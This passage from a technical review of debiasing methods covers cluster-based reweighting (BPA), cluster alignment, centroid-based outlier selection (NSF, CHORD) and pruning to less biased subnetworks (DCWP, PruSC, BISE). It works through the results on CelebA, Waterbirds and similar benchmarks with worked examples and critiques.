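where $N_k$ is the number of samples in the cluster. The clusters stay fixed, but the loss comes from the second network and changes as it learns.

4. Smooth the weights with a moving average. Each update keeps 70% of the old weight and adds 30% of the newly computed one.

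For example, a class might have two clusters, one with 900 samples and a mean loss of 0.1, and one with 100 samples and a mean loss of 0.8. Each sample in the large cluster gets a weight of $0.1/900 = 0.00011$, and each sample in the small cluster gets $0.8/100 = 0.008$, 72 times as much. Multiplying by the cluster sizes gives total weights of 0.1 and 0.8, so each cluster's total weight equals its mean loss, regardless of its size.

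This makes BPA vulnerable to small clusters of bad data. Twenty mislabeled samples with a loss of 2 that form their own cluster would have a total weight of 2, more than twice the combined weight of the other 1,000 samples. Mislabeled samples scattered across large clusters do much less damage. Five of them among the 900 would raise that cluster's mean loss only from 0.10 to 0.11, and all 900 samples would share the extra weight. An error set, by contrast, upweights each mislabeled sample individually.

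Seo and colleagues tested the two parts of the weight separately on blond hair in CelebA. The middle columns of the table apply each rule to the example with 900 and 100 samples, and the last column gives their results:

| Weight of each sample | Small cluster's share of the weight at first | Its share once both clusters have the same loss | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (ERM) | 10% | 10% | 41.02% |
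| Mean loss of its cluster | 47% | 10% | 57.44% |
| 1 / size of its cluster | 50% | 50% | 76.55% |
| Mean loss / size (BPA) | 89% | 50% | 82.54% |

The third column suggests why cluster size matters more than loss. A weight that depends only on the loss disappears once the network fits the small cluster, even by memorizing it. Dividing by cluster size keeps half of the weight on the small cluster for the rest of training. The loss-only version closely resembles GEORGE, according to Seo and colleagues.

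### How much of the gain comes from the clusters

CelebA has labels for 40 attributes, and gender correlates with many of them. Seo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of 26 attributes on which ERM's unbiased accuracy was more than five points below its overall accuracy. Their comparison includes class weighting, which only balances the two classes and doesn't look for a shortcut at all:

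| Worst-group accuracy | Blond hair | Average over 26 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.02% | 36.84% |
| LfF (last layer only) | 57.96% | 44.67% |
| GEORGE | 65.45% | 50.39% |
| Class weighting | 53.58% | 58.00% |
| BPA | 82.54% | 67.76% |
| Group DRO | 87.86% | 68.02% |

BPA almost matches group DRO on average, but class weighting alone achieves about two thirds of BPA's gain over ERM. BPA also balances the classes to some extent, because it clusters each class separately and gives each cluster a total weight that does not depend on its size. On pale skin, class weighting reaches 85.42% and BPA 88.60%, so the clusters add only about 3 points. They add 29 points on blond hair and 26 on wearing earrings.

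Some individual scores are very noisy. On "no beard", most methods score 20%, 30% or 40% in each run, apparently because the worst group has only ten test portraits.

On Waterbirds, BPA raised worst-group accuracy from 62.39% to 71.39%, compared with 68.02% for LfF and 80.82% for group DRO. It closed about half of the gap to group DRO, compared with nearly 90% on the blond hair task. These experiments used ResNet-18, so the results aren't comparable with JTT's 86.7% on the larger ResNet-50. On Colored MNIST at an alignment rate of 95%, BPA's unbiased accuracy (85.26%) was about the same as LfF's (85.15%) and slightly below group DRO's (85.88%).

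A developer who doesn't know whether a shortcut exists also needs a method that doesn't reduce accuracy when there isn't one. Seo and colleagues tried BPA on six CelebA attributes for which ERM's unbiased accuracy was close to its overall accuracy. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 80.97% to 84.10%. When the task was to name the colour in Colored MNIST, unbiased accuracy stayed almost the same (99.82% against 99.95%), while group DRO's fell by one percentage point.

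BPA also doesn't depend on one definition of the groups. In another test, Seo and colleagues defined the groups by gender alone or by gender and a second attribute, such as age or smiling. Across eight definitions, the same BPA model averaged 90.79% unbiased accuracy in classifying blond hair. Group DRO averaged 87.83%, although they trained it separately for each definition.

### Impure and irrelevant clusters

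Clusters don't have to match the groups exactly. Suppose a class contains 1,000 waterbirds, 50 of them on land, and k-means finds a cluster of 900 with 10 of the land images and a cluster of 100 with the other 40. Most of the small cluster is still on water. If both clusters get the same total weight, the land images' share of the class is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{10}{900} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{40}{100} = 20.6\%$$

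up from 5%. No choice of weights could raise it above 40%, the share of land images in the small cluster. JTT's error set imposes the same kind of limit.

If the clusters follow bird species instead, and 5% of each species is on land, the share stays at 5% whatever the weights are, so the method does nothing about the shortcut. It can also do harm, because a small cluster of unusual birds may get a large weight and push the network towards memorizing them.

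Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, measured how closely clusters follow the shortcut. They clustered each class using features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Their measure, *purity*, is the share of samples that have the most common attribute value in their cluster. Purity is already high if nearly everything in a class has the same attribute value, so the last column shows what a single cluster per class would score, calculated from the group sizes in *SAGE*:

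| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.66% | 86% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.17% | 58% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.49% | about 65% |

On CelebA, the clusters separate men from women almost perfectly. On Waterbirds, they remove only about half of the impurity, even with 180 clusters for 5,994 images. On MetaShift, a set of photos of cats on beds or sofas and dogs with benches or bikes, they are barely better than no clustering.

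Luo and colleagues suggest that MetaShift is harder because it has four kinds of background, and because cats and dogs look so different that this difference competes with the background. The second explanation doesn't quite work, since their method clusters cats and dogs separately, but differences among cats or among dogs could compete with the background in the same way.

*SAGE* uses its clusters to train an image generator, which then produces extra images for the rare clusters and a balanced set for refitting the last layer. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.2% to 79.1% despite the impure clusters, which suggests that adding variety can help even when the clusters don't isolate the shortcut. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting.

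Clusters can also be redundant. Luo and colleagues noticed that very similar images sometimes ended up in several clusters, which inflated their combined share of the generated pictures. *SAGE* therefore merges such clusters first. BPA doesn't, so if five of the eight clusters in a class contain women and three contain men, women get five eighths of the weight when all losses are equal. But BPA's results on several CelebA attributes changed little once $K$ was at least 4.

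### Aligning clusters instead of reweighting them

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasify*, look for the shortcut in an earlier layer. They trained a ResNet-18 on various CelebA attributes, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to predict gender from each layer's output. Gender was generally easier to predict from the shallow layers than from the deep ones. Methods that cluster the last layer's features may therefore miss some of the information about the shortcut, so Debiasify clusters the output of the second of the network's four blocks instead.

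The method adds clusters until the average variance within a cluster falls below a threshold. This gives eight clusters per class on CelebA and Waterbirds, and two on Fitzpatrick, a dataset of skin lesions in which skin tone is the spurious attribute.

Debiasify then changes the features instead of the sample weights. For each class $y$, it compares the distribution $P_y$ of the deep features with the distribution $P_{k,y}$ of the shallow features in each cluster $k$, and adds the squared distances to the loss:

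$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{y}\sum_{k} D^2\big(P_y,\, P_{k,y}\big)$$

The distance $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Pulling every cluster towards the same target makes the clusters more alike, so the shallow layer gradually loses the information that distinguished them. A second classifier on the shallow layer also learns to predict the labels, and another loss term keeps its outputs close to the final classifier's.

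Aligning clusters relies on a stronger assumption than reweighting does. If a cluster differs from the others in a core feature, such as beak shape, the alignment loss discourages the model from using that feature, and only the classification losses counteract this.

Bayasi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 80.05% on wavy hair in CelebA, compared with 65.74% for BPA and 66.79% for group DRO. On Fitzpatrick, they report 59.18%, compared with 36.73% for ERM and 56.12% for group DRO. Using the true groups instead of clusters made little difference on Waterbirds (88.32% against 87.76%) and lowered accuracy on Fitzpatrick to 54.64%.

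However, the clusters seem to account for only part of these gains. The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the alignment loss, the only part of the objective that uses clusters:

| Task | ERM | Debiasify without alignment | Debiasify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double chin (CelebA) | 21.33% | 69.85% | 78.69% |
| Wearing a necklace (CelebA) | 2.72% | 56.36% | 60.98% |
| Fitzpatrick | 36.73% | 46.54% | 59.18% |

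On the two CelebA tasks, most of the improvement over ERM comes from something other than the alignment loss. The ERM figures for these tasks are identical to those of Seo and colleagues, so differences in training may explain some of the improvement. The alignment loss contributes more than half of the gain only on Fitzpatrick.

Another problem with the Waterbirds comparison in *Debiasify* is that its figures for ERM, LfF, BPA and group DRO are those Seo and colleagues reported for the reverse task, recognizing the background. BPA scores 79.16% on that task but 71.39% on recognizing birds.

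### Samples nearer to the wrong class

*Let Samples Speak* splits each class without k-means. Its four-step method, neutralizing spurious features (NSF), calculates each class's mean feature vector, or *centroid*, and looks for samples that lie closer to another class's centroid than to their own.

**Identify.** A simple model, much like the earlier two-feature example, shows when this finds the right samples. A sample's features are $(Bs,\, y)$ plus noise, where $B$ is the strength of the shortcut and $s$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) equals the label $y$ with probability $\rho$, the alignment rate. The centroid of class $y$ is then $((2\rho-1)By,\; y)$. The squared distance from a sample to its own centroid, minus the squared distance to the other one, is

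$$d = -4\,\big(1 + (2\rho-1)B^2\, sy\big)$$

For an aligned sample, $sy = 1$ and $d$ is always negative. For a conflicting one, $sy = -1$, and $d$ is positive exactly when

$$(2\rho-1)B^2 > 1$$

At an alignment rate of 95%, $B$ has to exceed about 1.05. The linear model in the earlier example misclassified the conflicting samples under the same condition. The conditions match because a nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies any sample that is nearer to the wrong centroid. NSF is therefore closer to the error-based methods than its geometric description suggests, and it has the same weakness when the shortcut is not much stronger than the core feature. *Let Samples Speak* lists weaker biases as a limitation.

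**Neutralize.** In each class, NSF averages the features of the outliers and of the remaining samples separately, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. With $B = 3$ and an alignment rate of 95%, the ordinary centroid of class $+1$ has a shortcut value of 2.7. The two subsets have shortcut values of $-3$ and $3$, so their midpoint is zero, the same as the class centroid in unbiased data.

In the **eliminate** step, the method learns one scaling factor and one offset per feature dimension, shared by all classes, that move samples towards the midpoint of their class. In the simple model, the best factor is 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature. If the outliers differ from the rest in a core feature instead, this step would suppress that feature.

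**Update.** Finally, NSF trains a new last layer on the transformed features. Half of each batch consists of outliers that the transformation moved back to their own class, and the other half of samples that were on the right side from the start.

On Waterbirds, the transformation alone raised worst-group accuracy from 72.60% to 87.85%, balanced sampling alone raised it to 86.92%, and the two together raised it to 91.43%. Splitting the classes at random when learning the transformation gave only 73.99%, so the choice of samples matters. All of this takes seconds once the original network is trained.

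NSF learns its transformation on the validation set, which gives it an advantage on Waterbirds. According to *SAGE*, that set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. But its backgrounds are balanced, so $\rho = 0.5$ and the condition above can't hold there for any $B$. NSF still finds useful outliers, presumably because a real network mixes bird and background in the same feature dimensions, which the simple model keeps separate.

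The validation sets of the other benchmarks aren't balanced in this way. One of them is CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays with the labels ill and not ill:

| CheXpert | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.78% | 31.21% |
| JTT | 75.20% | 60.40% |
| NSF | 81.94% | 70.21% |
| Group DRO | 78.90% | 74.50% |

NSF gains 39 points in worst-group accuracy and loses about 8 in average accuracy, though its average is still higher than group DRO's. *Let Samples Speak* adds heat maps of the image regions that influence each model. On CheXpert, they highlight medical devices for the ERM model and clinically relevant areas for the debiased one. The CelebA heat maps are harder to interpret because the debiased model relies on the face instead of the hair, which would be an improvement for predicting gender but not for predicting hair colour.

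### Combining several feature spaces

A biased network's own features may be poorly suited to identifying its shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of GEORGE and NSF in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, although several of them had developed NSF. If the biased network entangles the shortcut with other variation, samples that conflict with the shortcut may be hard to distinguish from samples that are merely unusual. A network trained on different data for a different purpose may separate them better.

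CHORD uses several feature spaces, or *views*, of the same samples. One comes from the biased network. On most image tasks, six more come from pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINO. The last view consists of the biased network's features, rescaled so that directions with little variation within a class count as much as those with a lot. CHORD includes this view only if it passes a test of its usefulness.

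Each view splits every class by the centroid rule from NSF. CHORD doesn't need to match the features of different networks, because it only passes on the list of samples on each side of the split. It then tests each split in the biased network's feature space:

1. Calculate the midpoints and fit the transformation as in NSF, but with the view's split.
2. Keep the samples that are outliers in both the view and the biased network, and that return to their own class after the transformation. These are the *reversal samples*.
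3. Give each class an equal share of a view's total weight, divide it equally among that class's reversal samples, and average the weights over the views.
4. Train a new last layer on batches that are half reversal samples, drawn according to these weights, and half ordinary ones.

Suppose there are two views, and each finds reversal samples in two classes. Among waterbirds, the first view finds 50 and the second finds 10. A waterbird that only the first view finds gets a weight of $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2\cdot 50} = 0.005$. A waterbird that both views find gets $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2\cdot 50}+\frac{1}{2\cdot 10}\right) = 0.03$, six times as much. Agreement between views therefore increases a sample's weight, but CHORD doesn't require it.

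| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 90.40% | 82.00% | 73.40% | 68.70% |
| NSF | 91.12% | 84.27% | 73.12% | 79.51% |
| CHORD | 93.11% | 89.06% | 75.25% | 80.52% |
| Group DRO | 91.40% | 88.90% | 77.70% | 69.90% |

The CivilComments column should probably be ignored. NSF and CHORD score about ten points higher there than group DRO, which uses group labels, most likely because the figures come from different versions of the dataset. Without that column, NSF's average lead over AFR shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.9. CHORD still leads NSF by about 3 points, and its average is almost the same as group DRO's. On CheXpert, CHORD improves on NSF only slightly, from 70.21% to 71.43%.

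CHORD also worked on speech. Li and colleagues evaluated one model on CREMA-D, a set of recordings of actors expressing six emotions, using five definitions of the groups, including sex, race and age. Worst-group accuracy improved under every definition, rising on average from 59.63% to 67.02%.

The additional views contribute to the CelebA result. Adding any one of the six pretrained networks to the biased network's view raised worst-group accuracy from 84.27% to between 86.32% and 87.78%. When Li and colleagues replaced the splits of all six with random ones, accuracy fell from 89.06% to 75.28%, lower than with the biased network's view alone.

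The test in the biased network's feature space partly protects against a bad view. With CLIP as the only additional view, a completely random split gave 77.10% without the test and 83.42% with it. The test made no difference to CLIP's real split (85.90% in both cases). Since random splits also produce reversal samples, passing the test isn't evidence that a split follows a shortcut.

Li and colleagues also replaced the centroid rule with classification errors. When only the biased network's errors were used to split the samples, CHORD reached 82.33% on CelebA, compared with 44.39% for balancing the two sides of the split and retraining. Adding the errors of classifiers trained on the other views raised CHORD's result to 84.50%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from how CHORD uses the suspected samples, rather than from finding them with the centroid rule.

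CHORD uses the other networks only to help choose among samples that the biased network already places nearer to the wrong class. It therefore can't select a bias-conflicting sample that the biased network places nearer to the right class, even if that sample stands out clearly in the other networks. CHORD also keeps the biased network's features fixed, so it can't recover a core feature that the network never learned.

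## Pruning a biased network to a less biased subnetwork

Pruning switches off some of the weights or neurons in the layers that compute a trained network's features. Last-layer retraining leaves those layers alone and changes only how much each feature counts in the final decision. The idea behind debiasing by pruning is that a network that depends on a shortcut already contains a smaller network that depends on it less.

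Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the trained network and let the mask $m$ hold a 0 or a 1 for every weight. The subnetwork is $f(x;\, m\odot\theta)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The claim is that some $m$ gives higher unbiased or worst-group accuracy than the full network, without changing $\theta$. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, call this the functional lottery ticket hypothesis and report unbiased subnetworks even in models that rely on the shortcut. A developer without group labels also has to find the mask using biased training data.

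There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the methods below attach an adjustable number to each switch, freeze the weights and train only these numbers. *Unstructured* pruning has a switch for every weight, while *structured* pruning has one for every neuron or filter (a pattern detector that an image network slides across the picture). Structured pruning also makes the network faster on ordinary hardware.

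### Does a less biased subnetwork exist?

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, looked for such subnetworks under favourable conditions. They trained networks on Biased MNIST, where each digit usually appears on its own background colour, and then learned the masks on *unbiased* data with colour labels. The table gives unbiased accuracy with one switch per weight:

| Alignment rate | Full network | Subnetwork |
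|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.46% | 97.79% |
| 99.5% | 74.23% | 97.30% |
| 99.7% | 46.04% | 89.36% |
| 99.9% | 10.02% | 22.29% |

These networks have about half a million weights, so the mask might have learned the digits from the unbiased data instead of revealing something the network had already learned. Another experiment makes this less likely. After only 10 epochs of training at an alignment rate of 99%, the full network scored 16.7% and its subnetwork 46.4%, compared with 97.8% for the subnetwork after full training. The unbiased data and the number of switches were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the network had learned.

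At an alignment rate of 99.9%, the full network performs at chance and there is little to extract. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports the same failure for the masking method of Zhang and colleagues on images where the shortcut always predicts the label. The network ignored the core feature completely, and its subnetworks did no better than random guessing. Pretraining can prevent this, as it probably did when Kirichenko and colleagues found good bird features at an alignment rate of 100%.

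### Pruning for size is different

Developers usually prune networks to save memory and computation, and they want the smaller network to behave like the original. Pruning can hurt rare groups. If removing a filter halves the accuracy on waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, average accuracy falls by at most 0.6 points and the filter looks expendable.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier studies which found that pruned networks often match the original network's overall accuracy but do worse on underrepresented or complex classes, and that they are more sensitive to changes in the data.

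Compression doesn't remove a shortcut either. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (Park, Lee et al., 2022) tested GraSP, a standard compression method, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at an alignment rate of 95%. With 90% of the weights removed, unbiased accuracy was 44.21%, versus 45.66% for the full network. The paper's own debiasing method removed about as many weights and reached 60.24%, although it also fine-tuned the rest with a debiasing loss.

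### Why biased data produce a biased mask

The obvious way to learn a mask, minimizing the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the number of weights kept, fails. Park and colleagues use a linear model to explain why. The model has one core feature, which always matches the label, and $D$ shortcut features, each of which matches the label with probability $p$.

Take $D = 15$, $p = 0.99$ and equal weights on all 16 features. This is close to what they found in a simulation, where the average shortcut weight approached the core weight as $p$ rose to 0.99. Three very different masks are then right on practically every training sample:

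| Features kept | Training accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcuts are random |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 100% | 100% |
| All 16 | almost 100% | about 60% |
| Shortcuts only | almost 100% | 50% |

The training data give almost no reason to prefer the good mask. Park and colleagues express this as an upper bound on the training error. Let $\pi_c$ and $\pi_i$ be the probabilities of keeping the core feature and shortcut $i$, and let $\alpha_i$ be the weight of shortcut $i$ divided by the core weight. Then

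$$\text{error} \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_c + (2p-1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_i\big)^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2}\right)$$

Keeping any feature, shortcut or not, lowers this bound. On unbiased test data, $p = 1/2$, so the sum disappears and keeping the shortcuts no longer helps. An upper bound can't prove that training will keep the shortcuts, but it does show that the loss favors keeping them.

More conflicting samples change the reward. If a fraction $\phi$ of the training data consists of samples whose shortcuts all contradict the label, the factor $2p-1$ becomes $2p(1-\phi)-1$. This is zero at

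$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

or 0.495 for $p = 0.99$. Almost half of the samples must therefore be conflicting before the data stop favouring the shortcuts.

With unlimited data and training time, the full model would solve the problem without pruning. In the theory, each shortcut weight levels off at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.3 for $p = 0.99$, while the core weight keeps growing. But the core weight grows only logarithmically with training time, so the shortcuts are still important at the end of any realistic training run.

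### Debiased contrastive weight pruning

The method that Park and colleagues built on this analysis is debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP). It gets its conflicting samples from a biased model's errors:

1. Train a biased model, usually with LfF's generalized loss, and collect the samples it misclassifies.
2. Train the main network normally and freeze its weights.
3. Give each weight a probability of being kept, initially about 0.8. At every step, draw a random mask from these probabilities and adjust them to reduce a debiasing loss plus a sparsity penalty.
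4. Remove the weights whose probability has fallen to one half or below, and fine-tune the others with the debiasing loss.

During mask training, the debiasing loss upweights the suspected bias-conflicting samples by a factor of 80. Upweighting loses its effect when a large network memorizes these samples, but Park and colleagues argue that the constantly changing masks and the sparsity penalty make memorization difficult.

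The loss also has a *contrastive* part, which moves the internal representations of some samples together and others apart. In the linear example, two training samples of the same class have an expected cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of 0.96 before training. Between a training sample and a test sample of that class with random shortcuts, it is only 0.06. The contrastive loss tries to close this gap. For a sample with representation $z_i$, scaled to length one, it is

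$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{a} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $P_i$ contains the samples that should move closer to sample $i$, $a$ runs over the samples compared with $i$, and $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss pulls a suspected conflicting sample towards all samples of its class, but it pulls a suspected aligned sample only towards the conflicting samples of its class and pushes it away from other aligned samples. Weights that mainly encode the shortcut make this harder, so training tends to switch them off.

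The table compares DCWP with ERM, LfF and the earlier masking method, which uses the ordinary loss. The figures are unbiased accuracies, except for the Biased FFHQ portraits, where they are accuracies on conflicting images:

| Dataset | Alignment rate | ERM | Mask from ordinary loss | LfF | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 62.36% | 60.98% | 83.73% | 93.41% |
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 95.22% | 95.23% | 94.90% | 98.02% |
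| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.02% | 23.92% | 27.02% | 35.90% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.66% | 47.00% | 46.16% | 56.17% |
| Biased FFHQ | 99.5% | 52.25% | 54.75% | 56.50% | 60.35% |

The mask from the ordinary loss barely differs from ERM, as the analysis predicts. DCWP improves on both and on LfF in every row.

To find out how much of this comes from pruning, Park and colleagues trained networks with and without it on Colored MNIST at an alignment rate of 99%. They used a different optimizer here, which lowered the baseline:

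| Loss used to train the weights | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.10% | 50.29% |
| Upweighted | 73.20% | 84.79% |
| Upweighted and contrastive | 79.28% | 87.96% |

Pruning adds between 7 and 12 points, but upweighting alone adds 30. The mask in the top row also depends on upweighting, because its switches were trained with the upweighted loss. On CelebA, the debiasing loss raised worst-group accuracy from 47.02% to 67.85% without pruning and to 79.30% with pruning, slightly above JTT's 76.80%.

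DCWP tolerates a fairly poor error set. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99%, replacing its detector with an early-stopped ERM model cut the share of truly bias-conflicting samples in the set from 86% to 20%. Unbiased accuracy fell from 41.56% to 36.21% but was still higher than that of the best earlier method in the comparison.

Park and colleagues also tried resetting the remaining weights to their values before training, as is common in lottery-ticket research. This limited the gain, whereas fine-tuning the trained weights improved accuracy within a few iterations. The subnetwork's usefulness therefore seems to depend on its learned weights as well as on which connections remain.

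### Using clusters instead of errors

DCWP needs a separate biased model because a fully trained one makes too few errors. *Out of spuriousity*, by Le and colleagues, replaces the error set with clusters in the trained network's own feature space. Their method, PruSC, has three steps:

1. Cluster the training samples with k-means and draw a class-balanced subset, typically a tenth of the data. The subset includes every sample that landed in a cluster dominated by another class, and takes the rest evenly from the clusters.
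2. Learn a mask on this subset with the ordinary loss, a sparsity penalty and a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss moves a sample towards samples of its class in other clusters and away from samples in its own cluster, whatever their class.
3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the subset for two to five epochs with the ordinary loss.

If the clusters follow the shortcut, the contrastive loss breaks them up, and connections that only separate the backgrounds become a disadvantage. Defining the pairs by class alone reached a worst-group accuracy of only 61.5% on CelebA, compared with 89.7% for PruSC, presumably because it also pulls together samples that share the shortcut.

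Le and colleagues also tested PruSC on ISIC, a collection of skin images labeled benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images show a colored patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do, so the researchers added patches to malignant images to create the missing group for evaluation.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7% | 34.4% | 63.3% |
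| DCWP | 73.2% | 45.1% | 54.8% |
| Last-layer retraining on the PruSC subset | 67.7% | 48.8% | 74.6% |
| PruSC | 89.7% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| Group DRO | 88.7% | 59.0% | 87.0% |

PruSC does well on ISIC even though the ISIC training data contain no malignant image with a patch. Group DRO needed artificial examples of that group to run. On Waterbirds, PruSC does much worse than group DRO, and DCWP does worse than ERM. Le and colleagues suspect that a tenth of the Waterbirds training set is too small to cover the different birds, so the mask may remove features that matter for some of them.

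The CelebA experiments are hard to compare with those in other papers because the training set, listed in an appendix, has only 1,558 women who aren't blond, compared with more than 70,000 in the full dataset. Hair colour therefore matches gender on 96.4% of the images, a much stronger shortcut than usual. As evidence for the clusters, the paper reports that eight clusters separate the genders with a purity of 97.3%, but one cluster per class would already reach 96.4% on this training set.

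Another experiment on CelebA tests the claim about subnetworks more directly:

| Procedure | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 50.2% |
| Contrastive mask, no fine-tuning | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the subset, no mask | 78.9% |
| Ordinary mask, then fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| Contrastive mask, then fine-tuning (PruSC) | 89.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the subnetwork performs worse than the original network, so this experiment doesn't show that the original contained a less biased subnetwork that was ready to use. The mask still helps, because fine-tuning reaches 89.6% with it and 78.9% without it. The ordinary mask hurts, and fine-tuning can't repair the resulting network. It may have removed connections that the rare group needed, which is the usual risk of pruning for size.

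On CelebA, PruSC worked best with 40% to 50% of the weights removed. Both average and worst-group accuracy dropped when more than 70% were removed.

### Bias-invariant subnetwork extraction

*Bias In, Bias Out?* introduces bias-invariant subnetwork extraction (BISE) and by default tests the subnetwork without fine-tuning it. BISE learns the mask from the biased training set, but **its main version uses a bias label for every training sample**, such as the background colour or the person's gender, which puts it in the same setting as group DRO.

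BISE places a gate on the output $h_i$ of each neuron or filter:

$$\hat h_i = h_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(m_i/\tau) \ge 0.5\}$$

The gate is open if the adjustable number $m_i$ is zero or positive, and closed otherwise. All the $m_i$ start at zero, so training begins with the complete network. There are only 240 of them for the Biased MNIST network and 3,840 for the ResNet-18 used on CelebA.

A hard on/off gate has no useful gradient, so during the backward pass BISE ignores the threshold and uses the slope of the smooth function $\sigma(m_i/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ starts at 1 and halves every 10 epochs until it is below 0.001. For a gate with $m_i = 0.1$, the slope is about 0.25 at $\tau = 1$, 0.005 at 0.01 and practically zero at 0.001, so gates can switch easily at first but their settings gradually become final.

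The loss has two terms:

$$J = \mathcal{L}_r + \gamma\, I(\hat b, b)$$

$\mathcal{L}_r$ is the usual classification loss with a weight for each sample. With $C$ classes and an alignment rate of $\rho$, the weights in the synthetic datasets are

$$r_{\text{aligned}} = \frac{1}{C\rho} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{conflicting}} = \frac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}$$

For ten classes and an alignment rate of 99%, an aligned sample gets a weight of $1/9.9 = 0.101$ and a conflicting one gets $9/0.1 = 90$. Among 1,000 samples, the 990 aligned ones have a total weight of 100 and the 10 conflicting ones have 900. Unbiased data would have the same proportions, with only one digit in ten having its usual colour.

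The other term measures how much the network's features reveal about the shortcut. BISE attaches an auxiliary classifier to the last hidden layer and trains it to predict the bias label $b$. BISE then adjusts the gates to reduce the mutual information $I(\hat b, b)$ between the classifier's predictions and the true labels, while the classifier keeps training to find whatever information is left. The term measures all the available information only if the classifier is perfect, which De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge they cannot ensure.

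The table shows BISE with bias labels. The figures are unbiased accuracies, except for CivilComments, where they are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Alignment rate | Original network | Subnetwork | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Biased MNIST | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.18% | 55.38% | 57.22% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 22.03% | 21.94% | 34.18% |
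| CelebA | – | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| CivilComments (4 groups) | – | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

The subnetworks on Biased MNIST and CelebA are clearly better than the original networks even though no weight was changed, which is good evidence for the claim. The CelebA subnetwork also needs less than half the computation of the original. The CivilComments figure depends heavily on choosing the mask with a validation set, since the final mask reached only 67.9%. Pruning alone helped little on Multi-Color MNIST, which has two shortcuts at once.

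On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, BISE did not improve accuracy, but Nahon and colleagues raised it from 20.50% to 52.02% with a structured mask learned on unbiased data. Both groups started with the same type of pretrained network, so a much better subnetwork evidently existed, but a biased training set was not enough to find it, even with bias labels. Similarly, when De Moura Matos and colleagues ran the earlier method on biased data from Biased MNIST, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%.

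They also compared BISE with simpler ways of choosing filters on Biased MNIST, without fine-tuning. Random pruning quickly destroyed accuracy. Magnitude pruning, which removes the filters with the smallest weights, did so more slowly but never beat the original network. Only BISE's learned ranking raised accuracy, so having fewer filters doesn't explain the gain.

### Where the gain comes from

Removing parts of the BISE loss shows what the gates learn from. These results are for Biased MNIST at an alignment rate of 99%, where the original network scores 88.9%:

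| Sample weights | Bias-information term | Accuracy | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement over an ordinary mask comes from the sample weights. Adding the bias-information term to the weights improves the result by 0.1 points, much less than the variation between runs, and using the term alone does slightly worse than the ordinary mask. The term mainly makes the network smaller. After pruning, a new classifier trained on the features could still predict colour with 82.1% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for the original network. BISE therefore seems to work mostly by making the final prediction depend less on colour, rather than by removing colour from the features.

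This makes BISE closer to the upweighting methods than its description suggests. It fits a reweighted loss by choosing gates instead of changing the network's weights. The gates may still have an advantage, because 240 of them leave little room to memorize the roughly 600 conflicting images. The ablation can't confirm this, since it doesn't train the ordinary weights with the same reweighted loss. The experiments on DCWP and PruSC do include that kind of comparison, and adding pruning to the complete loss or fine-tuning procedure improved their results by about 9 to 11 points.

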